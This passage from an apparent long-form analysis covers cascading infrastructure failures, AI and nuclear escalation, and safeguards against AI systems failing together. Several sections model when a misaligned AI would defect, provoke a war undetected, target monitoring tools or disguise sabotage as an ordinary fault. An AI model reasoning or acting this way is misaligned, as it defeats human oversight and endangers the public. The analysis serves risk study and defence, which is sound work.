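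The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m. It sold around 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, while prices were rising. Its selling had helped to start the crash, but after the pause it sold more than twice as fast without visible harm because there were buyers again. The exchange stopped the cascade by interrupting the feedback, without finding or removing the original cause.

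Other safeguards made things worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price fall so that staff could check what was happening, including whether the prices were errors. Several firms feared a "cataclysmic event" that they had not yet heard about. Some switched to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could handle only some of the shares. Each firm's caution made sense, but so many withdrew that hardly anyone was left to buy. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

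In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow plunged nearly 1,000 points and briefly erased $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00 p.m., and the Dow closed only 348 points down. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The causes are not entirely settled, and *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, from the securities industry trade association SIFMA, also lists illegal spoofing, in which traders place orders to mislead others, among the main ones.

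The exchanges already had circuit breakers that could halt the whole market, but the fall on 6 May did not trigger them. Regulators soon added a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved 10% within five minutes. Under the market-wide limits for S&P 500 futures in April 2025, a fall of 7% or 13% would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% would end it for the day (Newsquawk, *US Equity Market Circuit Breakers*, 2025). Market-wide circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, when the pandemic hit (MWCB Working Group, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group*, 2021).

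Pauses work unusually well in a stock market. All trading in the E-Mini happens on one exchange, which can halt it, and a 15-minute wait doesn't endanger anyone's life. AI systems that run hospitals, ports and power stations have no common point where they can all be stopped, and some of them can't safely stop at all.

### Seventy-eight minutes and eleven days

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 spread much more widely and took far longer to repair, although it was hardly a cascade. CrowdStrike is a cybersecurity company whose Falcon software runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent out a file of settings for detecting new kinds of attack, and the file crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in the company's checking software let the faulty file through, and that staff trusted the check partly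 because similar files had worked since March.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. One crashed computer did not generally make its neighbours crash, so n was huge and m was small. The damage still reached people who had never heard of CrowdStrike, because other services depended on those machines. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* describes television stations going off air, flights being disrupted and hospitals cancelling appointments.

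Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. By 5 p.m. Pacific time on 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Reaching that level took almost eleven days from the release, roughly 200 times as long as the faulty file had been available.

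The company promised to send future files to a small group of computers first. If it had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, the fault would have hit about 80,000 of them instead of eight million, provided someone noticed before the next batch. An AI company updating a widely used model also has to choose between releasing the update gradually and sending it to everyone at once. A gradual release limits n but not m. It is hardest to insist on during a war or cyberattack, when customers want an urgent fix everywhere immediately.

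### A missing address at Amazon

The Amazon Web Services outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 shows more clearly how one failure leads to another inside a cloud provider. According to the company's published account, it began just before midnight Pacific time in northern Virginia, when two copies of an address-management program interfered with each other. One applied an outdated set of internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service, and the other then deleted that set as obsolete. Other programs could no longer find the database. The automatic system could not correct the record, so engineers did it by hand, finishing at 2:25 a.m.

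That did not end the outage. The system that keeps track of Amazon's physical servers relies on the database, and it had lost its connections to many of those servers. When it tried to restore them all at once, the attempts took so long that they expired before finishing and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited the incoming work, restarted some of the machines and cleared the problem by 5:28 a.m.

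New servers then started up before their network settings had reached them. An automatic health check wrongly classified working equipment as faulty and removed it from service, which reduced capacity further. Engineers switched off this automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., and services were back to normal early that afternoon. The outage lasted more than 14 hours, almost 12 of them after engineers had repaired the original fault.

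Ordinary automation caused these failures, not AI agents. But companies may increasingly use AI agents to respond to outages. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a post on the reliability blog Surfing Complexity, compares this to automating a control system. A control system has to be more complex to handle more kinds of trouble, and AI agents are extremely complex. That could make them better at repairs nobody has planned for, but they would also be one more thing that can fail. An agent that runs on the cloud service it is supposed to repair could become unavailable just when engineers need it.

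### Nine agents and a sepsis test

A bad output spreads only if whoever receives it doesn't catch it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents that behave well alone also catch problems when they work in a team. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

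The goals of keeping patients safe and saving money conflicted. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and treating only 27 people would already have brought the average cost to $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much safety to give up.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a lone agent with a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that ran on the same model. They ran each arrangement about 30 times for each of five Claude models. The table shows how far the team's safety score fell below the lone agent's. In the sepsis task, the score is the share of cases caught. In the news recommendation task, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

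| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a gap of 59 points, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. But it had the smallest gap in the news task, so a company can't predict how a team will behave from the model's ability or from its behaviour on another task.

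To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tried the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and attempted a fix. The Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than the lone agent. Agents on teams tended to stay within their assigned part of the work, even when they saw harm that they would have dealt with alone. This is partly good, since an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work without permission can also cause harm.

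Across the five models, the lone agent's average advantage in the sepsis task was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once the analysis adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing. The researchers did not control which teams did these things, so the analysis can't prove that they caused the gap. In the news task, these behaviors accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

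Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole team and to make one coding agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the lone agent's level. In the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

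These teams faced no emergency, and all used Claude models. But the results suggest that the chance of catching a bad output, the c in the arithmetic above, depends on how people divide the work as well as on how good the model is. One manager could appoint a safety lead for eight agents, but nobody has that authority over a hospital, its wholesaler and the cloud company they both use, so each may assume that an odd order is someone else's responsibility.

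### Why each step needs its own argument

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* sets out one possible route from a fault to a permanent loss. A dangerous AI process has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, and attempts to intervene fail. A civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and people fail to preserve or restore what they need for a viable future. The paper argues that each step needs its own evidence. A well-documented outage, for example, is good evidence that failures spread but little evidence of whether people could ever recover.

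The route has six steps. If each had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole route would have about a 1.6% chance of happening. At 90% per step, the chance would be 53%. The paper gives no estimates of its own, and its point is that a persuasive argument for one step does not make the rest likely.

However, the steps can share causes. A war might start the cascade, occupy the people who would stop it and destroy the spare parts needed for recovery. Estimating the probabilities of the later steps from peacetime outages and multiplying them will therefore underestimate the risk in wartime. The paper makes a similar point about safeguards. Protections that look separate may depend on the same communications or institutions, so counting them is less useful than finding out what they depend on.

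The paper also points out that a country may still have engineers, transformers and fuel but lose the reliable communications and clear authority it needs to organise them. Failures can then reinforce each other, for example when a communications breakdown delays the repair crews who would restore communications. The paper cites network models in which linked systems are more fragile than the same systems on their own, but it warns that applying these models to real infrastructure requires evidence about actual dependencies and protections. Feedback can also dampen a disturbance, as it did when buyers returned in 2010.

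The three outages support the first part of this route, since failures spread quickly and reached people far from the original fault. But in each case intervention worked, after 13 minutes on the stock market, 78 minutes at CrowdStrike and several rounds of repair at Amazon. All three happened while the rest of society was functioning normally. Even a long outage would not have proved that the loss was permanent, because recovery could still have come later.

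### When something resists the repair

In 2010, the fund's selling program stopped when it finished its order. The computers that CrowdStrike's file crashed stayed down until someone repaired them. At Amazon, automatic systems undid some of the engineers' progress, but they did not resist when engineers switched them off. None of these cases resembles the end of Christiano's scenario, in which people can't get rid of influence-seeking systems.

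Defecting AIs would slow recovery if they kept disabling systems while engineers made repairs. Suppose 1,000 systems are down and engineers can restore 100 a day. Without interference, they finish in ten days. If defecting AIs disable 60 a day, the engineers gain only 40 a day and need 25 days. If the AIs disable 100 a day, 1,000 systems stay down even though the engineers still restore 100 a day.

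A defecting system could also choose its targets. An ordinary fault hits whichever computers are exposed, many of which have few others depending on them. A system that wanted to keep people from regaining control would attack the most heavily used services, which raises d, or the monitoring tools, which lowers c. It could keep the exchange from pausing trade, or imitate a normal fault so that engineers spent the first day looking for a bug.

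The same system would be exposed to the cascade, since it also needs electricity and working networks. If it pushes m above 1 in a network it relies on, it may lose its own data centre before people lose theirs. Limited, well-chosen failures would serve it better, but they need more planning than a cascade that starts by accident.

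## Crises that AI systems cause or worsen

The wars, floods and cyberattacks discussed so far have causes other than AI, but AI could also cause such crises. Fast AI progress could give governments reasons to fight each other, automated military systems could turn a small clash into a large one, and a misaligned system could provoke a war because it expects to gain from it. Crises like these would be more likely when dependence on AI is heavy.

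### Wars over AI

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the risk of nuclear war will rise during an AI takeoff, a period when AI automates scientific research and speeds up changes in technology, including weapons. His argument doesn't depend on AI systems being misaligned, and he sets aside wars that misaligned systems start on purpose.

He distinguishes two risks. In "fundamental instability", the new circumstances leave no peaceful arrangement that every government has an interest in keeping. For example, one country may be about to outmatch all others and be unable to credibly promise not to disempower them. In "failure to navigate", a peaceful arrangement exists but leaders don't reach it. They may misjudge their position and hold out for a better deal, or the arrangement may be so unfamiliar that they can't build trust in it in time.

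Much of the argument applies the bargaining theory of war to states. The commitment problem gets worse because a country far enough ahead would not need to fear retaliation for breaking a promise. Faster progress also gives each state more secrets, and a country that believes it has a better weapon can't prove it, even with a small demonstration, without letting its rivals study the weapon. Leaders may also misunderstand a situation that changes every few months. A dictator who expects AI to replace his human supporters has less reason to care that a war would be unpopular.

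Cotton-Barratt also gives a rough argument that doesn't depend on these mechanisms. If we knew only that AI would disrupt the present balance, we might think the risk of nuclear war was as likely to fall tenfold as to rise tenfold. The average of these two outcomes is about five times today's risk. But this result depends on the width of the range. If the risk were equally likely to halve or double, the average would be only 25% above today's risk.

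Cotton-Barratt thinks failure to navigate is the simpler risk to reduce, through better analysis for decision-makers, less nationalistic ways of describing the challenge, and early agreements to share power over AI as well as its benefits. In the comments on *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, one reader doubted this, because events would move fast and security officials with classified information would make the decisions. Cotton-Barratt replied that he meant only that what needs to happen is fairly obvious, even if it is very hard to achieve. Another reader objected to his hope that AI tools would help citizens oversee their leaders, because the same technology could help leaders steer public opinion, and leaders usually have more money and better networks. This seems right, and Cotton-Barratt expects the risks to increase before trustworthy tools exist.

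### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

The more destructive a war would be, the less reason a state has to attack a rising rival. In the earlier bargaining example, two equally strong sides could each expect 40 of 100 units from a war that destroyed 20. If a nuclear war would destroy 90, each could expect only 5. A state would then gain by attacking only if it expected to keep fewer than 5 units in peacetime, which is unlikely while it can still retaliate against its rival's cities.

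James Fearon, the political scientist whose theory of war Cotton-Barratt uses, doubts that AI will remove a nuclear state's ability to retaliate (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). An attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at about the same time, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. If an attack had 200 targets and an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would destroy them all only 13% of the time. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the chance of missing each target could be no more than about 1 in 1,900. The defender could also add decoys or smuggle weapons into the attacker's country in advance.

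Fearon's case is strong for large arsenals. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) agrees that such arsenals will probably remain secure in the near term, but thinks that smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders could also attack because they fear a disarming strike, even if such a strike is impossible.

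The contributors disagree about whether faster AI development makes this danger worse. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage expects speed to make companies and countries cut corners on safety. Cotton-Barratt would welcome a lasting slowdown but worries that a temporary pause could make the period after it more explosive.

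A war over AI would probably be a bad opportunity for a misaligned system to defect, because the data centres would be among the first targets. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. If states carried out those threats, they would destroy much of what a defecting system would hope to control.

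### Escalation by accident

Two states can also end up in a war that neither wanted. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of unintentional nuclear escalation. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Kind | What happens | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent | A government uses nuclear weapons because its information is wrong | An AI system reports an attack that isn't happening |
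| Catalytic | A third party's hostile act sets two states against each other | Hackers use AI to disrupt one state's command network, and it blames its rival |
| Accidental | Human and machine failures combine, and a launch follows without a proper decision | Exhausted operators and a faulty automated procedure fail to stop each other |

An AI system could cause or worsen a nuclear crisis without controlling any nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues describe risks from AI in the electricity grids and intelligence databases that nuclear forces rely on, from AI-made disinformation and cyberattacks, and from drones that follow submarines so closely that this looks like preparation for a first strike. SIPRI adds that nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment. For example, the same American satellites warn of both nuclear and conventional attacks, so a state that used AI to disable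 them in a conventional war might seem to be preparing a nuclear attack.

AI Frontiers' guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The commentary predicts that AI will instead raise the risk of nuclear war through arms racing, misjudgement and shorter warning times. Hypersonic missiles that use AI to manoeuvre could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide, down from 15 to 30.

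Some leaders might be willing to automate part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once officials switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the arsenal semi-automatically if it detected signs of a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin, although a few human operators remained involved. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A leader who fears being killed in a first strike may care more about guaranteeing retaliation than about keeping personal control. Governments have not agreed on a definition of human control, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

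Automated escalation is more likely with conventional forces. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments program their red lines into fleets of border drones, partly to look tough in negotiations. One violation triggers an automatic response, which crosses one of the other side's red lines, and so on.

Automating military responses could make a border incident more likely to become a major war and leave less time to prevent it. Suppose that ten steps separate the incident from a major war, and that at each step there is a 50% chance that the side under attack responds with greater force. The incident then becomes a major war about 0.1% of the time. If programmed rules raise the chance at each step to 90%, it does so about 35% of the time. If officers take six hours over each response, the ten steps take two and a half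 days, which leaves time for a phone call between the two governments. If automated systems take ten seconds over each response, the ten steps take less than two minutes.

In such a war, every drone might do what its designers intended, so the AI systems would cause a disaster without malfunctioning or defecting. They would fail to stop because of how the two sides' rules interacted, much as the selling program and the high-frequency traders spurred each other to keep trading in 2010. This could happen even if the systems had no model or aim in common.

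Several things can limit escalation in these crises. Commanders can require human approval before each larger step, and AI could improve early warning, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out. Countries that store warheads apart from their missiles have more time to discover a mistake. Nuclear states also don't always respond to provocation with nuclear weapons. Russia didn't when Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against its bomber bases and an early-warning radar, which are part of its nuclear forces. Payne's simulated nuclear crises ended much worse, but their rules rewarded escalation.

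Wars over AI and accidental escalation would both become more likely as governments rely more on AI. If rapid AI progress tripled the rate of crises, the chance that a crisis brings the first unrecoverable moment would rise from 22% to 53% in the fast case of the recovery-margin model. This partly answers the objection that fast progress leaves too little time for a crisis to occur, though nobody has measured how much AI raises the rate of crises.

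### A war provoked on purpose

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tells a story in which a misaligned system secretly takes control of its developer's computers and spreads to several countries. It provokes a war between the United States and China to weaken both before it attacks humanity. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare, not a prediction, and says his guesses about how such events would unfold are "probably wildly off".

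The story shows how a system could use a crisis as a tool. It is little help in judging whether many systems would defect together, because one system dominates from early on. Other companies' AI systems oppose it and warn people about it, but officials dismiss the warnings because those companies would benefit from slowing the leader down. Its only AI allies are its own copies and the replacements it made to share its goals.

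Clymer's system also expects to win without the war, and starts one only to improve its odds. The table shows when that would make sense for three invented systems. As before, complying is worth 40, a failed attempt 0 and success in peacetime 100. Success after a war is worth 80, because the war destroys a fifth of what the system wants to control. People stop a system if they discover it trying to start a war.

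| | Weak | Middling | Dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in peacetime | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Chance of starting a war undetected | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Chance of success once the war has begun | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Value of defecting in peacetime | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Value of starting a war, then defecting | 11 | 54 | 74 |
| Best choice | Comply | Start a war | Defect in peacetime |

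Only the middling system gains from starting a war, and only slightly. The weak system probably can't start one without getting caught, and the dominant system doesn't need to. If the war destroyed two-fifths of what the middling system wanted, as in the earlier example of a destructive war, starting it would be worth 41, less than defecting in peacetime. For the dominant system, a war that destroyed nothing of value would be worth 92, just above the 90 it could expect without one. Clymer's system is close to this case because it has prepared to rebuild industry without the existing economy.

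A system that starts a war also can't choose how large the war becomes. Fearon argues that even a very advanced AI could not predict whether a war would turn nuclear, because the outcome depends on too many hidden interactions. Clymer's story is consistent with this. The system hopes for a nuclear war, but officials become suspicious of how the fighting began and the war stays conventional. The two countries later make an emergency treaty against their common enemy. In reality, officials might become suspicious early enough to expose the system.

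### Whether the others would join

An AI system that can start a crisis can wait until it judges that people could no longer recover during one, rather than rely on a war breaking out while the recovery margin is low. But choosing the date doesn't settle when other systems would defect.

Suppose again that a takeover needs 60 of 100 systems in peacetime and 30 during a war. If the system that starts the war has 30 loyal copies in place, it needs no allies and can tell its copies when to act. If it has only 10, it needs 20 other systems to defect when they see the war. Those systems can't distinguish it from any other war, since the deception works only if nobody can. They therefore have the same doubts as before about whether this is the right crisis and how many others would act. The system could tell them that it started the war, but one of them might report it.

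Suppose 40 other systems are misaligned, and the system planning the war treats every number of defectors among them, from 0 to 40, as equally likely. It needs 20 defectors, so it has a 50% chance of getting enough. It also has an 80% chance of starting the war undetected, which makes its overall chance of success 40%. Success is worth 80, so the plan is worth 32. Complying in peacetime is worth 40, so the system doesn't start the war.

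If the same war broke out without the system's help, the system would run no risk of exposure, and defecting would be worth 40. Complying would be worth only 30, as in the earlier distracting war. The system would therefore defect during a war that it would not have started.

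## Preparing for a crisis in which AI systems fail together

Organisations can prepare for AI systems failing together without knowing whether the systems would malfunction or defect. The table lists a safeguard for each way a crisis could cause this.

| What a crisis does | Safeguard | Cost | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves people less able to recover | Manual procedures, spare parts, trained staff | Wages and stock that sit idle in most years | Staff lose the skill, or the crisis uses up the spares |
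| Pushes single systems into errors and broken rules | Tests with failing tools, conflicting orders and short deadlines | Slower releases | Models recognise the test, or the real crisis is different |
| Exposes a weakness that many systems share | A mix of models, with a limit on each one's share | More suppliers to check, and sometimes a worse model | The models have the same weakness |
| Makes defection pay | Limits on the authority AI systems gain in an emergency | Slower decisions when speed matters | Officials waive the limits |
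| Gives systems a signal to act together | Monitoring of messages between systems | Less privacy, more staff on call | Systems act on public events without messages |
| Lets one failure cause others | Automatic halts, and separation between systems | Lost trade and convenience | Some systems can't stop safely, and a halt can itself do damage |

Manual fallbacks probably deserve the most money, because they help whatever caused the AI systems to fail. A hospital that can still order medicines by phone is better off after a flood, a cyberattack, a faulty update or a defection. Each of the other safeguards deals with only part of the problem.

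### What a fallback costs

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano found it hard to see how people could withstand a cascade of automation failures without a large-scale effort to depend less on brittle machines, "which might itself be very expensive", though he gave no estimate. If a wholesaler replaces 100 clerks with AI but keeps 20 more who could move essential orders by hand, those 20 cost a fifth of the saved wages every year, for a crisis that may never come. A rival that keeps none can charge less. Christiano expected the same problem between countries, where states that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. A rule that binds all competitors would remove the disadvantage within one country but not between countries.

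A fallback built once only delays the point at which the recovery margin runs out. In the recovery-margin model, 20 extra points delay it by two years if dependence on AI uses up 10 points a year, and by four months if dependence uses up 60. To keep the margin from running out, people have to expand the fallback as dependence grows. For example, a regulator could bar an organisation from handing an essential task to AI until its staff had shown that they could take it back for a week.

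Such a drill would also test the AI. A hospital could switch off its agent's approval tool for an hour on a quiet night, with a pharmacist standing by, and see whether the agent waits, asks for help or buys from an unapproved supplier. The agent would have trouble recognising the test because everything else around it would be real. But an hour-long drill can't imitate a week-long flood, and a hospital can't safely rehearse the worst cases on real patients. It may be cheaper to give the agent a second authorised route, such as a pharmacist's phone number, so that it still has a permitted way to order if one tool fails.

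Separating systems makes the remaining safeguards easier to operate. If each system has five others depending on it, people have to stop more than 80% of failures from spreading to keep a cascade from growing. With three, they have to stop just over two-thirds, which exhausted staff might still manage.

### Emergency authority with an end date

People can limit emergency authority by giving it an end date. A government could, for instance, let an AI system ration electricity during a war, with the authority ending after 60 days unless a named official renews it. In the earlier example, each crisis permanently removed 10 points from the recovery margin because people kept the emergency arrangements. If end dates restored eight of those points, the margin would fall by an average of 11 points a year instead of 15, and would reach the danger level in a little over six years instead of under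 five. Renewal is the weak point, because the official who decides will probably rely on the system by then.

An end date also gives a misaligned system a reason to defect before its authority lapses, just as a declining state may prefer to fight early. Withdrawing the authority in small steps would weaken that reason. Granting less authority at the start would avoid the problem, but people may route ambulances more slowly than the AI would have, and some patients would die as a result.

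### The Loss of Control Playbook

The most concrete advice on limiting AI systems before a crisis is *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which Stix and colleagues published in November 2025. Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape control, or on how strong those abilities would have to be. The playbook therefore concentrates on three things outside the model, which the people deploying it can decide today:

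- **Deployment context** is the combination of what a system is for and where it runs. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army has a very different context from one that picks the army's targets.
- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to open cloud accounts.
- **Permissions** are the actions it has authorisation to take with them. A system may be able to read a social media site without having permission to post there.

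Stix and colleagues treat critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes contexts, where a malfunction would do severe harm and people would have little time to respond. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. For other uses, they recommend examining how a failure could spread to connected systems, then giving each system only the affordances and permissions its task requires. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. The hospital's agent would get the ordering tool but not the open internet, and could buy only from approved suppliers up to a fixed amount.

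The advice is good, and cheap compared with a fallback, but it is hard to follow in a crisis. Stix and colleagues want people to reassess the limits at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. A flood changes the context overnight and leaves nobody free to reassess them, and the hospital's director will want the agent to buy from anyone who has stock. The hospital would do better to decide beforehand which permissions widen in which emergency, who can approve the change and when the permissions narrow again.

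Least privilege gives each AI system only the access its tasks require. A hundred agents limited this way could still together run a country's medicine supply, with nobody left who could do it by hand. The limits make each failure smaller, but they don't restore people's ability to recover if all the agents fail at once.

Stix and colleagues doubt that their framework will last, because they expect economic and military competition to push people into giving AI systems wider access. They also think later systems might persuade people to grant more access or find ways around the limits. If society reaches the point where a fault could cause a loss of control, they recommend preventing that loss indefinitely with several layers of protection, including emergency plans, tests, monitoring and restrictions on what AI systems can do.

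### Ten safeguards that fail together

Several safeguards protect better than one only if they don't always fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether methods for making AI systems safe fail under the same conditions. Suppose a catastrophe requires all of ten safeguards to fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

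Real safeguards fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together, and even a modest overlap in the causes of failure greatly raises the chance that all of them fail at once. Suppose each of ten safeguards fails 10% of the time, and a fifth of those failures come from one condition that defeats all ten. That condition arises 2% of the time, so the chance of total failure is about 2%, or 200 million times the estimate for independent safeguards. Adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would leave the chance at about 2%, while adding one that failed just as often but for unrelated reasons would cut it to about 0.2%.

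Dung and Mai checked seven safety methods against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies train models now: training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and letting a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. These three share nearly all their weaknesses. For example, each could fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging work were about as hard as doing it.

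In theory, the best affordable combination of methods is debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them. Each method covers the other's weaknesses, except that neither solves the problem that a model may behave well in situations like those in its training and dangerously outside them.

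Six of the seven methods have that weakness, and a crisis would expose it. A war puts many AI systems in situations unlike their training in the same week, so methods that looked like separate layers of protection in calm conditions could fail together. The seventh method is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without acting. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to use it.

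These ratings are judgements, not experimental results, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Dung and Mai write that deception or collusion could defeat one method, in which people split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, but their summary table doesn't reflect this. They also left out monitoring, safety tests and rules on deployment. That omission is encouraging, because some safeguards work however the model behaves, such as a spending limit in conventional software or a pharmacist who can check an order by phone.

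Extra safeguards can also cause failures. One objection in a LessWrong discussion, *godzilla strategies*, is that adding safeguards makes a joint failure less likely only if none of them raises the chance of failure. During Amazon's 2025 outage, an automatic health check raised that chance by removing working equipment.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed part of such a crisis with people playing the president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, starting in spring 2025. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest.

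In the first half, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The participants' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
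| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess about who was behind the attack would be harmful. Uncertainty about further attacks also made participants favour more aggressive action. They looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In every run, though, they doubted that the government could shut down such machines on a large scale, and they did not know what to unplug first.

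The second half is set a week later, after investigators have established that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories, without communicating or revealing a motive. In all four runs, participants wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care, and a channel to China set up before the crisis.

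Participants in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications needed to organise any of this. In two runs, participants could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by that stage. Smith and colleagues conclude that preparation has to happen beforehand, and list three priorities: a way to analyse AI systems and trace attacks quickly, infrastructure that can keep running on backups, and a detailed response plan.

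The exercise shows what informed people would want, but not whether it would work, because nobody tested the backups or the counterattacks. The scenario also identified the culprit after a week. In Christiano's version, a real war might already be under way, and officials would have good reason to blame the enemy for what AI systems were doing. They might take far longer than a week to suspect the AI systems, and they would then need the enemy's help. The no-regret steps are therefore the most useful result, because they don't depend on finding the culprit in time.

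### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

About a year after the RAND exercises, the United States and China announced a channel similar to the one participants had asked for. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that Presidents Trump and Xi ended a September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. In a fact sheet published that night, the White House promised a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

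As of mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. The RAND participants faced the same danger in the first half of their exercise. A telephone line would help only if each government believed what the other told it, and rehearsing false alarms together in peacetime might build some of that trust.

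The leaders met again in Shenzhen that month. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

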